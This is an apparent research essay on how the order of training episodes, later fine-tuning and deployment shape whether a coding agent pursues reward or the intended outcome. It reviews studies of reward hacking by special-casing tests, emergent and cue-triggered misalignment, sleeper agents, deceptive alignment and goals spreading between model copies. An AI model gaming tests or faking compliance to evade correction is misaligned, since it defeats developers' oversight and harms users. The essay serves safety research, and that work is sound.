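The essay considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a score from a reward model. An agent that cares only about passing correct tests gets less reward than it could by also passing incorrect ones and scoring higher with the reward model. If an agent instead wants a high number in the log files, whether training reinforces that motive depends on how the agent can raise the number. If its best option is to pass the tests, the real reward rises too, so training reinforces the motive. If it can edit the log files directly, the real reward doesn't change, so training doesn't reinforce the motive.

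Several different motives do as well as possible under this scheme. One is reward-seeking, and another is a long-term goal of almost any kind, if the AI sees that it must score well now to have influence later. A patchwork of narrow motives can do equally well if each covers the cases the others miss. Since selection alone doesn't determine which of these develops, Mallen adds what he calls implicit priors, such as habits from pretraining and a preference for simple or fast computations. The prediction combines priors and selection much as a Bayesian combines prior beliefs with evidence, and in Bayesian reasoning the order of the evidence doesn't affect the conclusion.

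Mallen also gives a reason to expect more varied training to favor broad motives. Whenever the AI has no habit suited to a new kind of task but knows what would score well, training strengthens its general motive to score well. An early penalty for one exploit wouldn't stop this, since an AI that wants reward can drop that exploit. But if developers use only a handful of grading methods, a set of narrow motives may be enough to score well.

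Mallen says that if each update depends heavily on the patterns already present, as in his example of the abandoned hack, a single typical episode can't represent training, and the model "isn't going to be very helpful". He considers such path dependence somewhat plausible.

The two views may be closer than they look. Mallen notes that many current models probably finish training without certain reward hacks because they never explored them, and he attributes this to the prior. The effect on everything that follows is the same whether a hack was always too unlikely to be tried or early penalties made it so. The two views then disagree about how often early episodes, as opposed to pretraining, make a behaviour too unlikely for the agent to try.

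### Maze agents with a first and a second goal

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on order. Agents searched small random mazes for an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for every other step. Brown and Young first trained 12 agents, each with a different goal, then made eight copies of each and trained every copy on one of eight second goals. This produced 96 agents with two stages of training, for a total of 108 including the original 12. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

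Each test maze contained two objects, a situation these agents had never met in training. The 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that had never belonged to a goal, formed 276 possible pairs. Each pair was one test environment, and each agent attempted 100 mazes in it.

Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between objects, but they mostly did. For each agent, Brown and Young scored every object so that the difference between two scores predicted which object the agent would reach first. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right in 89.73% of cases. This average covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. Because the scores come from each agent's own choices, the figure is evidence that the agents had coherent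 preferences, but it doesn't show how training produced them.

The first goal still clearly affected the agents' preferences after the second stage. One agent was trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross of a different colour. It learned to value crosses but kept a strong preference for blue things and for diamonds. Across all the two-stage agents, a feature that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than it did in agents whose training differed only in having another feature in its place.

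This is close to a branching comparison, since agents with different first goals went through the same second stage and still differed at the end. But the first stage began from random weights and was as long as the second, while the argument is about a few divergent episodes in a long training run. The second stage also did nothing to discourage the first goal, since an agent that still seeks blue diamonds loses no reward when it has to find a cross in a maze without any.

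When the two goals had a feature in common, the first goal also affected what the agent learned from the second. An agent trained first on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Its preference for red had grown instead. Gradient starvation would predict this, because an agent that already goes for red things can find the red cross without learning about its shape. Some agents' scores didn't drop when the goal changed, because the new goal had a feature they were already pursuing.

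When two goals shared a feature, swapping the two stages could change the agents' final preferences considerably, and agents often valued the cross shape much less if it came second. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

They then tried to predict preferences from the training history alone, without using the agent's choices. The results for their model and three simpler alternatives are below. "Error" is the average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, so lower is better.

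| Prediction based on | Error, all 298 agents | Error on two-stage agents after fitting only one-stage agents | Right favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, in order | 0.1513 | 0.1851 | 87.71% |
| Both stages, order ignored | 0.1534 | 0.2018 | 87.10% |
| Last stage only | 0.2041 | 0.2644 | 77.28% |
| Nothing (every outcome equally likely) | 0.3679 | 0.3776 | – |

The predictions get much worse without the first stage but hardly change without the order of the stages. Order matters more when the model is fitted without data from two-stage agents and then used to predict them, but the version without order is still far more accurate than the version without the first stage. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for a small part of the variation, and add that their model may not capture them fully. In these mazes, what an agent trained on mattered much more than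 which goal came first, which favours the behavioral selection model.

Each agent had only one random seed, so a difference between two agents could be due to chance, although averages over many agents are more reliable. All agents used the same architecture and algorithm, and none trained in more than two stages. Brown and Young mention research suggesting that far longer training might weaken the influence of early goals.

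### Training as a series of projections

The model behind these predictions is simple enough to work by hand. It describes an agent by a short list of numbers $w$, and describes a goal by a list $\phi$ that has a 1 for each feature the goal possesses and a 0 for each it lacks. A matrix $S$ records how salient each feature is to the network. The agent's value for a goal is $\phi \cdot Sw$. If training on a goal runs until nothing changes any more, the numbers move from $w_0$ to

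$w = w_0 + \dfrac{v^* - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^T\phi \rVert^2}\, S^T\phi$

where $v^*$ is a target value that is the same for every goal. The numerator is the shortfall, the difference between the target and the agent's present value for the goal. Training makes up the shortfall by raising the features that the goal has, the salient ones most. If there is no shortfall, training changes nothing. In geometrical terms, each stage moves $w$ to the nearest point at which the current goal has the target value, which is a *projection*.

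The following illustration applies the formula to the coding agent, with invented numbers. The two features are "visible tests pass" and "problem solved". The agent starts with no value for either, both are equally salient except in the last row, and the target value is 4. On a faulty test, the agent must choose between an action with only the first feature and an action with only the second. Its chance of choosing the tests is

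$\dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{value of tests} - \text{value of solution})}}$

"Both together" means training on sound tests, where the rewarded action has both features.

| Training, in order | Value of passing tests | Value of solving the problem | Chance of choosing the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Both together, then tests alone | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| Both together, then tests alone, then solutions alone | 4 | 4 | 50% |
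| Tests alone, then both together | 4 | 0 | 98% |
| Both together, with tests twice as salient | 3.2 | 0.8 | 92% |

In the top row, sound tests split the target of 4 equally between the features, giving each a value of 2. The agent favors neither feature, and a divergence could push it toward either one, so this is the open target of Step 1. The second row adds divergences that reward passing the tests without solving the problem. The value of passing the tests is 2 short of the target, so it rises to 4, and the agent chooses passing the tests over solving the problem 88% of the time, as predicted in Step 2.

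The third row illustrates the view that later training can override the first divergences. Rewarding only solutions raises the value of solving the problem to 4 as well, and the agent returns to 50%. It still cares about the tests as much as before, but now cares equally about the user's problem. Reversing the order of these two divergences would give the same result.

The fourth row is the strongest case for Step 3. The agent first learns from episodes in which passing the tests is rewarded and the problem remains unsolved. When sound tests follow, the rewarded action already has a value of 4, so there is no shortfall and the agent never learns to value solving the problem. The second row has the same kinds of episodes in a different order, and the result there is 88% instead of 98%. Psychologists call this effect *blocking*. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food, for example,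 learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light. But the decisive episodes in this row came before any sound tests, while the argument usually starts from a model that has already had many of them.

The last row illustrates the view that inductive bias settles the target. The agent has met no divergence, yet it would choose the tests 92% of the time. Salience affects both how fast a feature's number grows and how much that number adds to the value, so a ratio of 2 to 1 in salience becomes 4 to 1 in value. Divergences that reward solutions alone would reverse this preference in the model, raising the value of solving the problem from 0.8 to 4 and reducing the chance of choosing the tests to 31%.

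A target value of 4 makes the effects look larger than they were in the mazes. Brown and Young's fitted value corresponds to about 1.43, which would lower the 88%, 98% and 92% to 67%, 81% and 70%. The formula also assumes that the agent always finds the rewarded action, so it leaves out cases where an agent gets stuck because it stops trying something.

The formula can also compare two copies of the agent in the top row, one given divergences that reward only tests and the other given divergences that reward only solutions. The first copy then chooses the tests 88% of the time and the second 12%. If both copies go back to sound tests, the gap of 76 percentage points never closes, because training on both features together changes their values by the same amount. If both copies instead alternate between rounds of divergences that reward only solutions and rounds of sound tests, the gap falls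 to 38 points after the first round of divergences, 7 after the second and 2 after the third. In this model, the effect of the first divergences is permanent if no others follow, but temporary if later training keeps supplying divergences that favour one feature.

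## Whether main training, later fine-tuning or deployment decides

In the projection model, the first divergences had a permanent effect only if no others followed. Developers usually fine-tune a commercial language model after its main training, perhaps to make it safer or to specialize it for one kind of work. Users then give it tasks that may separate reward from intended outcome in ways nobody planned. If one of these later stages can replace the target that main training produced, the first divergences in main training may have little effect on what the model ends up pursuing.

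### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Emergent misalignment shows that late training can change a finished model. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already completed its ordinary training, on 6,000 coding tasks. Every example answer contained an undisclosed security hole. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

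Six thousand examples changed GPT-4o's behaviour, though they were very few compared with its earlier training data, so its main training had evidently not fixed that behaviour permanently. This doesn't quite refute the claim that early episodes can settle a target, because a settled target only has to survive ordinary further training, and here every example pushed in the same direction. But companies often fine-tune models on narrow tasks, for example to test security, so a similar push could happen by accident.

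How far fine-tuning moves a model also seems to depend on its earlier training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the same insecure code. One had only been pretrained, and the other had also gone through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The pretrained version gave more misaligned answers. They advise caution about the size of the gap, because the questions were asked inside a coding template, where a program that displays "join my cult" is both insecure code and a misaligned answer. The broad misalignment probably draws on pretraining text, since Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues matched the internal features behind it to web documents about villains and domination (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026).

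### How easily further training reverses it

Undoing misalignment takes much less training than causing it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a GPT-4o model that became misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure programs. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and the same amount of training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. This looks like strong support for the view that later training decides what a model pursues.

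But 120 programs can't have taught the model from scratch how to talk about politics or its own ambitions. GPT-4o had learned that in its earlier training, and the secure code only brought it back. So the result fits the opposite view just as well, that a large body of earlier training sets a default and the model returns to it readily after a small disturbance. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could start with a model whose earliest broad tendencies were bad, train it to behave well, and see how few bad examples would undo that training.

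The reversal was also incomplete, as some kinds of misaligned behaviour were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, which suggests that unrelated good examples mostly stop the bad behaviour from spreading and do less to correct the original habit. The same work warns that light fine-tuning may not cure other forms of misalignment, but it advises developers to prioritise checking the data near the end of training, which makes sense if late data have the most influence on the finished model.

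Later training could change a model's behaviour without changing whether it pursues reward or the intended outcome. A reward-seeking coding agent given a new set of sound tests would soon start writing sound programs, because they would now score well. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that a small amount of high-quality training might redirect such a model's work in this way. The agent would still be pursuing reward, but this would show only if reward and the intended outcome diverged again.

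### Bad behaviour that returns with a cue

Retraining can also remove a behaviour from the situations that developers test and leave it in others. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure training data, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without the instruction. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers with the same instruction.

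By that measure, later training removed nearly all the problem. Much more of it remained when the experimenters mixed the two kinds of data in one round of training. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without the coding instruction but 22.3% of the time with it. Even with 90% insecure code, the model still looked aligned on the standard questions.

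Comparing these two experiments gives rare, tentative evidence that the latest training data affects a large language model more than the earliest. In the sequential experiment, insecure code made up 6,000 of the 16,000 examples (37.5%), yet far less misalignment remained than when it made up 20% of a mixture. Good examples seem to reduce misalignment more when they come last than when they are mixed with the bad ones. However, the experimenters did not design this comparison, and the total amount of training may have differed.

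Mixing good and bad examples may do lasting harm because it teaches the model when to behave badly. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples causes both a general shift in behaviour and tendencies tied to features of the context. Good examples of a different kind contradict the general shift but not the tendencies tied to context. The resulting model follows something like an if-else rule, behaving badly when those features are present and well otherwise.

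The cue can look harmless. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and only those for fish dishes contained poison. A GPT-4o model trained with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Those answers went well beyond bad recipes. Inoculation prompting also created cues, which could include instructions that meant the opposite of the original prompt.

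A tester who doesn't know the cue can badly underestimate how often a model will misbehave. The overall rate is

$\text{overall rate} = \sum_c w_c\, m_c$

where $w_c$ is the share of requests that belong to context $c$ and $m_c$ is the rate of misaligned answers in that context. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of users' requests resemble the coding cue, that the model gives misaligned answers to 22.3% of those, and that it never does so otherwise. The overall rate is then about 0.45%, or some 4,500 misaligned answers per million requests. A test made up of general questions would find none.

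Similarly, if the coding agent learns to special-case tests and developers then train it to be honest in conversation, it may go on gaming tests when it works in a code repository. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic's reward-hacking models kept up to 70% of their misalignment on agentic evaluations after safety training on chat-like prompts. They also cite work on *sleeper agents*, models that experimenters trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. In some conditions, that behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and training on inputs chosen to expose it.

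None of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments used reinforcement learning, but they moved closer to it by training GPT-4.1 on its own answers. The original inoculation prompt then brought out misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. So contextual triggers may be a smaller problem when a model learns from its own attempts, but the experiment gives no reason to expect them to disappear.

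Developers could instead try to suppress the bad tendency while the model is learning from the flawed data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with a mild penalty on the internal features linked to misalignment. By the second pass through the data, training had bypassed the penalty. A stricter method, which blocked the relevant directions in the network altogether, still worked after a second pass. A mild early correction may only delay an exploit that faulty graders keep rewarding.

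### The pull of earlier training

There is also a theory of why late training might fail to last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, describe language models as *elastic*, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They compare a model's training datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a stiff spring less than a soft one, and a large dataset acts like a stiff spring:

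$|D_i| \cdot \Delta_i \approx \text{the same value for every dataset } i$

Here $|D_i|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta_i$ is how far a disturbance moves the model away from it. If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times the size of the alignment dataset, a disturbance that moves the model one unit away from the pretraining data moves it 1,000 units away from the alignment data.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B, on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe answers started out safer, but their safety fell faster. The decline then slowed, presumably because the models were already close to their pretrained behaviour. In similar tests, the initial decline was steeper for larger models and for models with more pretraining.

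In another experiment, they saved successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained them on each other's answers. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers consistently gave a lower loss than the reverse, though in one case the losses were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. The two losses also come from different texts, and the earlier version's answers may simply be easier to predict.

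If the spring comparison is right, a handful of divergent episodes acts as the softest spring, so later training would quickly undo their effect unless they had pushed the model in a direction that pretraining already favoured. But the theory can't show that the first data matter less than the last, because its derivation treats the model as if it learned from all the datasets together. It predicts that a large dataset outweighs a small one, whichever came first. It also fits GPT-4o's quick recovery only loosely, because that model went back to being a well-behaved assistant rather than to predicting web text.

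*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the theory to models that developers keep fine-tuning. It adds that the examples where the model's predictions differ most from the answers it has to learn are much more disruptive than others. An episode that rewards an exploit the model would normally avoid could be disruptive for the same reason. If so, a developer who only counted the later examples, without checking their content, would learn little about the risk that they would change a target the model had already settled on.

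### Arguments about what a model learns first

The models in these experiments presumably did not try to protect their targets. Hubinger's 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, considers a model that would. A *deceptively aligned* model behaves well in training only so that it can get through training and pursue a different goal later. It would do what its developers wanted in every divergent episode while keeping its own goal, so further training could not correct that goal. It would then matter a great deal when a model becomes capable of this.

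Hubinger starts with a model that has learned rough stand-ins for the intended goal, like the CoinRun agent's habit of running right. Developers keep adding episodes in which the stand-ins fail. If these episodes correct the model's goal before the model understands that it is in training, it would gain nothing from deception, and the corrected goal is stable.

If the model understands its training before its goal matches what the developers want, it could score higher by using that knowledge. Training can make the model do so by making it care about whatever the developers want. That takes many small corrections, since there are many slightly wrong ways to pick out "what the developers want". Training can also extend the existing goal over a longer period. A model that wants to collect coins forever has a reason to do whatever its training rewards now, so that it survives to collect coins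 later. Hubinger thinks this is a shorter route to a high score. After that, a model that wants coins gets exactly as much reward as one that wants stamps or paperclips, so the reward no longer tends to change the goal.

He expects understanding to come first. Improving a stand-in that already mostly works gains little, and developers use far more computing power on pretraining, which teaches a model about the world, than on fine-tuning, which shapes its goals.

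According to the opposing argument, order also matters, but the expected order is safer. Pretraining gives a language model a good idea of what it means to follow instructions and behave ethically before it has any long-term goals. When fine-tuning starts to give it goals, they attach most easily to ideas it already has, and whenever a stand-in diverges from the intended goal, training also pushes the model toward those ideas. A model also has no reason to deceive its trainers unless it cares about what happens after training ends. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights, moves in small steps. If a step made a short-sighted goal slightly less short-sighted, deception would not yet be worthwhile, but the model would lose some reward on the current task.

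The two arguments differ most over whether a model can develop long-term goals before it is aiming at the right thing. The point about small steps is a good reason to doubt that training would lengthen a goal just to make deception possible. It is less reassuring if developers lengthen goals for their own reasons, by training agents on projects that take weeks. Under the opposing argument, developers may do this, but probably late, after the model has learned to do what people want on shorter tasks.

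Neither argument comes with an experiment that tests its predicted order. Both concern the order in which a model acquires abilities and goals, and give no special role to the first few divergent episodes. If Hubinger is right, divergences can correct a model's goal until the model learns to fake compliance, and after that they change only its behaviour. Before that point, the hundredth divergence could correct the goal as well as the first. Hubinger leaned slightly towards the view that training usually reaches much the same result whatever path it takes. In that case, he thought, a preference for simple solutions would favour deception, and a preference for fast ones would discourage it.

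### What can settle a target in deployment

Suppose the coding agent first encounters a faulty test while working for a user, and adds a special case to pass it. If its weights are fixed and it keeps no memory, the next session starts from the same state, so the episode reveals a disposition but doesn't change it. An experience in deployment can decide what the agent pursues only if it leads to a weight update, enters a memory that later sessions use, or affects the developers' next training run.

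When weight updates come from users' ratings, the users are the grader, and their ratings can be wrong in the same way as the test for 1900. Someone who doesn't know the century rule may give top marks to a program that gets it wrong. One mistaken rating among millions would hardly matter, but if users consistently prefer answers that look finished or agree with them, every round of training pushes the model toward such answers. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. Going back to earlier weights removes the effect of bad training completely, so we can't learn from a successful rollback whether further training could have removed it.

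Deployment and training can overlap, because developers may score some of what a model does for users and train on the results. The model may not know which sessions are used this way. For the question of what the model comes to pursue, an episode counts as training if it leads to an update, whether it is a customer's task or an internal test.

Memory can carry an experience forward without any change to the weights. An agent might write in a shared file that odd tests should be handled with special cases, and later sessions would read this and do the same. Redwood Research gives the real example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X for a while after an accidental trait had spread. Deleting a bad memory should end its influence if someone finds it and no copies have reached other files or the training data.

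Redwood Research worries about a more serious version, in which one copy of a model adopts an ambitious long-term goal during a difficult task and passes it to other copies through memory files or shared chat channels. A copy with such a goal has more reason to recruit others than a copy that pursues only reward for its current task. Deployment could therefore settle what main training left open, by making a goal common that training never reinforced. This is speculation about future systems.

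A reward-seeking model might be especially easy to change in this way. During training, it can always choose actions by their expected reward. In deployment, it may find convincing evidence that nobody is scoring its work or updating its weights. It might then act as if it could still be in training, fall back on other motives, or think about what it really wants and reach an unpredictable answer. All three responses fit its training record, so this is a new divergence that would be hard to create in training beforehand.

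When developers train a model on another model's outputs, it can pick up what the other model learned from its experience. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a GPT-4.1 model was trained on insecure code and then produced sequences of numbers. The experimenters removed sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still make another model misaligned. So if developers train a model on a deployed agent's work, removing the visible exploits may not remove everything the agent learned from them.

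### When an evaluation stays valid

An evaluation before reward first diverges from the intended outcome can show a model's existing tendencies, but not what the model will learn once they diverge. The result can look reassuring even after the decisive training has begun. Betley and colleagues tested several copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every 10 steps while training some on secure code and others on insecure code. For about 40 steps, their alignment evaluations showed no clear difference between the two groups, although the groups were already writing different code. After that, the probability of misaligned answers rose steadily in the insecure group and levelled off or fell in the secure group. An evaluation at step 30 would have missed the problem, and no single step decided the outcome.

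A model's internal activity may reveal misalignment before its answers do. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that appears when GPT-4o reads the words of morally dubious characters. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, this feature was already substantially more active, but the model gave no misaligned answers on the standard test. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. But these were separate models trained on different mixtures, so the result doesn't show how early the feature would reveal misalignment in a single model. The researchers also knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, which developers often won't.

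A clean result shows less when the test is small. Dubiński and colleagues asked each model eight questions, 100 times each. If all 800 answers are fine, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate of bad answers to those questions is below about 0.37%, which is close to the 0.41% they found with the coding cue. More answers would lower this limit, but only for the kinds of prompt tested.

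A mid-training check becomes out of date when later training could have changed the model's target. New coding tasks with faulty tests could do this, but data that seem irrelevant can matter too. For example, a few examples of correct health advice changed how a model trained on insecure code answered questions about quite different subjects. It is safest to repeat the check after every substantial round of training, using prompts that resemble each kind of data the model has learned from.

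Checks before release also can't cover goals that spread between copies in deployment. To test for such spread, Redwood Research suggests an exercise in which testers control a small, possibly random share of a model's actions and try to make the other copies misbehave. If they succeed, a good result at the start of deployment is weak evidence of how the model will behave a month later.

Deceptive alignment would make it even harder to choose when to test a model. A model that doesn't yet understand its training can't fake good behavior in an evaluation, but most of the training that could change it is still ahead. Testing the finished model avoids that problem, but by then the model may know enough to recognize what the testers want to see.

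## Whether developers can choose which divergences come first

A well-timed evaluation can only show developers what a model already pursues. If the first divergences decide what it will pursue, developers could build those divergences themselves and make sure the score favours the intended outcome. Putting the tasks in the right order would not be enough to do this.

### What the choice requires

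Suppose the developers of the coding agent want its first divergence to favour solving the user's problem over passing the visible tests. They can use the leap-year task with the faulty visible test for 1900 and add a hidden check that fails code that special-cases 1900 to pass that test. A sound check is easy to write because the developers know the leap-year rule, and a script can compare the agent's answers with the correct ones for every year from 1600 to 3000.

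This only helps if the developers have thought of the right rival target. Suppose the agent has learned to write code that looks convincing to a reader. The correct rule with a tidy comment serves both that aim and the user, so the score doesn't push the agent from one to the other. Separating the two aims would take a task in which the right program looks clumsy and a wrong one looks elegant.

The check also has to be right wherever the two targets lead to different actions. Most software has no complete list of right answers, so the hidden check is another set of tests with its own mistakes. Even a reward that developers add to improve behaviour can create a new divergence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a reward meant to encourage honesty in its model Mythos Preview. The model kept gaming it by adding disclaimers and caveats, so the grader was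 rewarding the appearance of honesty.

The agent must also try both actions. If it seldom adds the special case, a planned episode will usually produce only correct programs, which all score 1 and so change nothing. Developers could make the special case more common, for example by telling the agent in the prompt that the visible tests matter, but the agent may then learn something that applies only with that prompt.

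Developers have to do all of this before an accidental divergence favours the wrong target. They may not know when that happened, because a faulty test in a large collection of programming tasks looks like any other until someone checks it.

### How often a planned divergence comes first

An invented example shows what the timing involves. Let planned divergences make up a share $p$ of training episodes and accidental ones a share $a$, all shuffled together. The chance that a planned one comes first is

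$\dfrac{p}{p+a}$

With $p$ at 1% and $a$ at 0.1%, the chance that the first divergence is a planned one is 0.91. On average, the first accident comes at about the thousandth episode, after about ten planned divergences. Over 10,000 episodes, the agent meets about 100 planned divergences and 10 accidents, and the chance that it meets no accidents is roughly 1 in 22,000.

Developers can put the planned divergences at the start of training instead of shuffling the tasks. One of the planned divergences is then certain to come first, provided that developers have checked those tasks properly. The ten accidental divergences still happen later, so this helps only to the extent that early episodes have a lasting effect.

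In the toy model of the coding agent, where equal pushes in opposite directions cancel, 100 planned divergences would outweigh ten accidental ones regardless of order. But this applies only if they all involve the same exploit. A hundred penalties for special-casing would help offset ten rewards for ending the program before the tests run only if what the agent learns about one exploit transfers to the other.

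The result also depends heavily on the accident rate, which developers have to guess. Here planned divergences stay at 1%:

| Share of accidental divergences | Chance that a planned one comes first | Accidents in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 10 |
| 1% | 50% | 100 |
| 10% | 9% | 1,000 |

The bottom row may be too pessimistic, but assuming that only 0.1% of episodes are divergent may be too optimistic. When Anthropic reviewed the reinforcement learning environments in its production mix in April 2026, it flagged over 10% of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. The share of divergent episodes was presumably lower, because a flawed environment doesn't produce a divergence in every episode and some of these flaws probably didn't favour one target over another.

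### How common divergences have to be

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how many divergences it takes to prevent a wrong goal, and whether a training method can find them without knowing what the wrong goal is. In the paper, a *level* is one configuration of an environment, such as a maze with a piece of cheese in a particular place. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy, or way of acting, that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the intended one. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the wrong goal falls short of the best possible result on the intended goal by more than a margin $C$.

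Their first theorem explains why rare divergences may not be enough. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in deployment. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and training stops when the agent's average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If

$\alpha \le \varepsilon$

then at least one policy that training would accept pursues the wrong goal perfectly in deployment, and loses more than $\beta C$ of the intended reward there. The reasoning is short. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. If 1% of the levels are distinguishing, for example, it loses at most 0.01, and training that tolerates a shortfall of 0.02 can't rule it out.

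Under the theorem, training may end with such a policy, but this isn't guaranteed. Which acceptable policy training finds depends on inductive bias, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out. The theorem also takes into account only the share of the levels, not their order.

They tested the idea in three small grid worlds, with shares of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also with none and with nothing else. The standard method, *domain randomization*, draws levels at random from a fixed mix. It stopped producing agents with the wrong goal only when distinguishing levels were fairly common:

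| Environment | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Share needed with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, which takes keys | Collect keys | About 10% |

Agents trained with smaller shares of distinguishing levels still did well on ordinary levels, but capably pursued the wrong goal on the distinguishing ones. In the CoinRun experiment, 2% was enough, so a share that works in one environment may be too small in another. Training for much longer made agents in the dish maze slightly more robust.

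These thresholds are discouraging for a developer who hopes that a few early divergences will suffice. In the corner maze, an agent learned the wrong goal even when 1% of levels contained divergences that favoured the intended one. But because those levels were mixed in at random throughout training, the experiment doesn't show what effect the same number of divergences would have had at the start.

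### Letting the training method find them

The remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose uses *regret*, the difference between the best reward a policy could have earned on a level and what it did earn:

$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$

Here $\theta$ is a level, $\pi$ the agent's policy and $V$ the average reward under the intended goal. An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't. If an adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, the agent trains mostly on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so pursuing the corner loses it a lot of reward instead of almost none.

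A second theorem shows that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of minimizing its worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward on every mix of levels the adversary could have chosen. If deployment contains only such levels, the policy can't be pursuing a wrong goal that would lower its reward there by more than $\varepsilon$.

The experimenters tried two approximations to this ideal adversary. *Prioritized level replay* draws levels from the ordinary mix, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps the high-regret ones for further practice. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the levels it has kept. For each method, they tried estimating the best possible reward as the highest reward the agent had ever earned on that level, and also tried using the exact value, computed by a maze-solving algorithm.

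In the corner maze, every version prevented the wrong goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, while random sampling needed about 10%. ACCEL with exact answers was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. In a variant where ACCEL's changes could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, it could prevent the wrong goal even when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels. So developers may not need to think of the rival target themselves, if the method can search a space of tasks that includes some where pursuing that target does badly.

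The estimate based on the agent's best past reward sometimes failed. In the environment with keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random sampling. Distinguishing levels there have few chests, so an agent rarely earns a high reward by chance, and the estimate then understates how much it could still gain. Software tasks are closer to this case than to a maze that an algorithm can solve exactly.

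### When the reward is wrong where the goals diverge

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward reliably favours the intended goal on distinguishing levels. They acknowledge that in practice reward functions may be wrong in just these unusual cases, and suggest that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain there.

A grader error violates this assumption, and the remedy may then cause the problem it was meant to prevent. In the faulty leap-year task with no hidden check, an agent that writes the correct rule scores 0 when it could have scored 1, so its measured regret is 1, the highest possible. An agent that adds the special case has a regret of 0. A method that selects tasks with high regret would therefore keep giving the honest agent the faulty test until it learned the exploit.

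With the estimate that takes less compute, this would start with the first successful exploit. Until then, the agent's best past score on the task is 0, so there appears to be nothing to gain. Once a special case happens to pass the test, the task looks like one the agent can do but usually fails, and the method selects such tasks for further training. Under random sampling, the agent might not have seen the same faulty test again for thousands of episodes.

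The same search could still be useful if developers separated finding tasks from training on them. A reviewer could inspect each high-regret task and fix any mistakes in its grader before the agent trained on it. This takes time and expertise, and the mistakes are harder to spot when the agent writes better programs than the reviewer does.

### Training a model not to care about a feature

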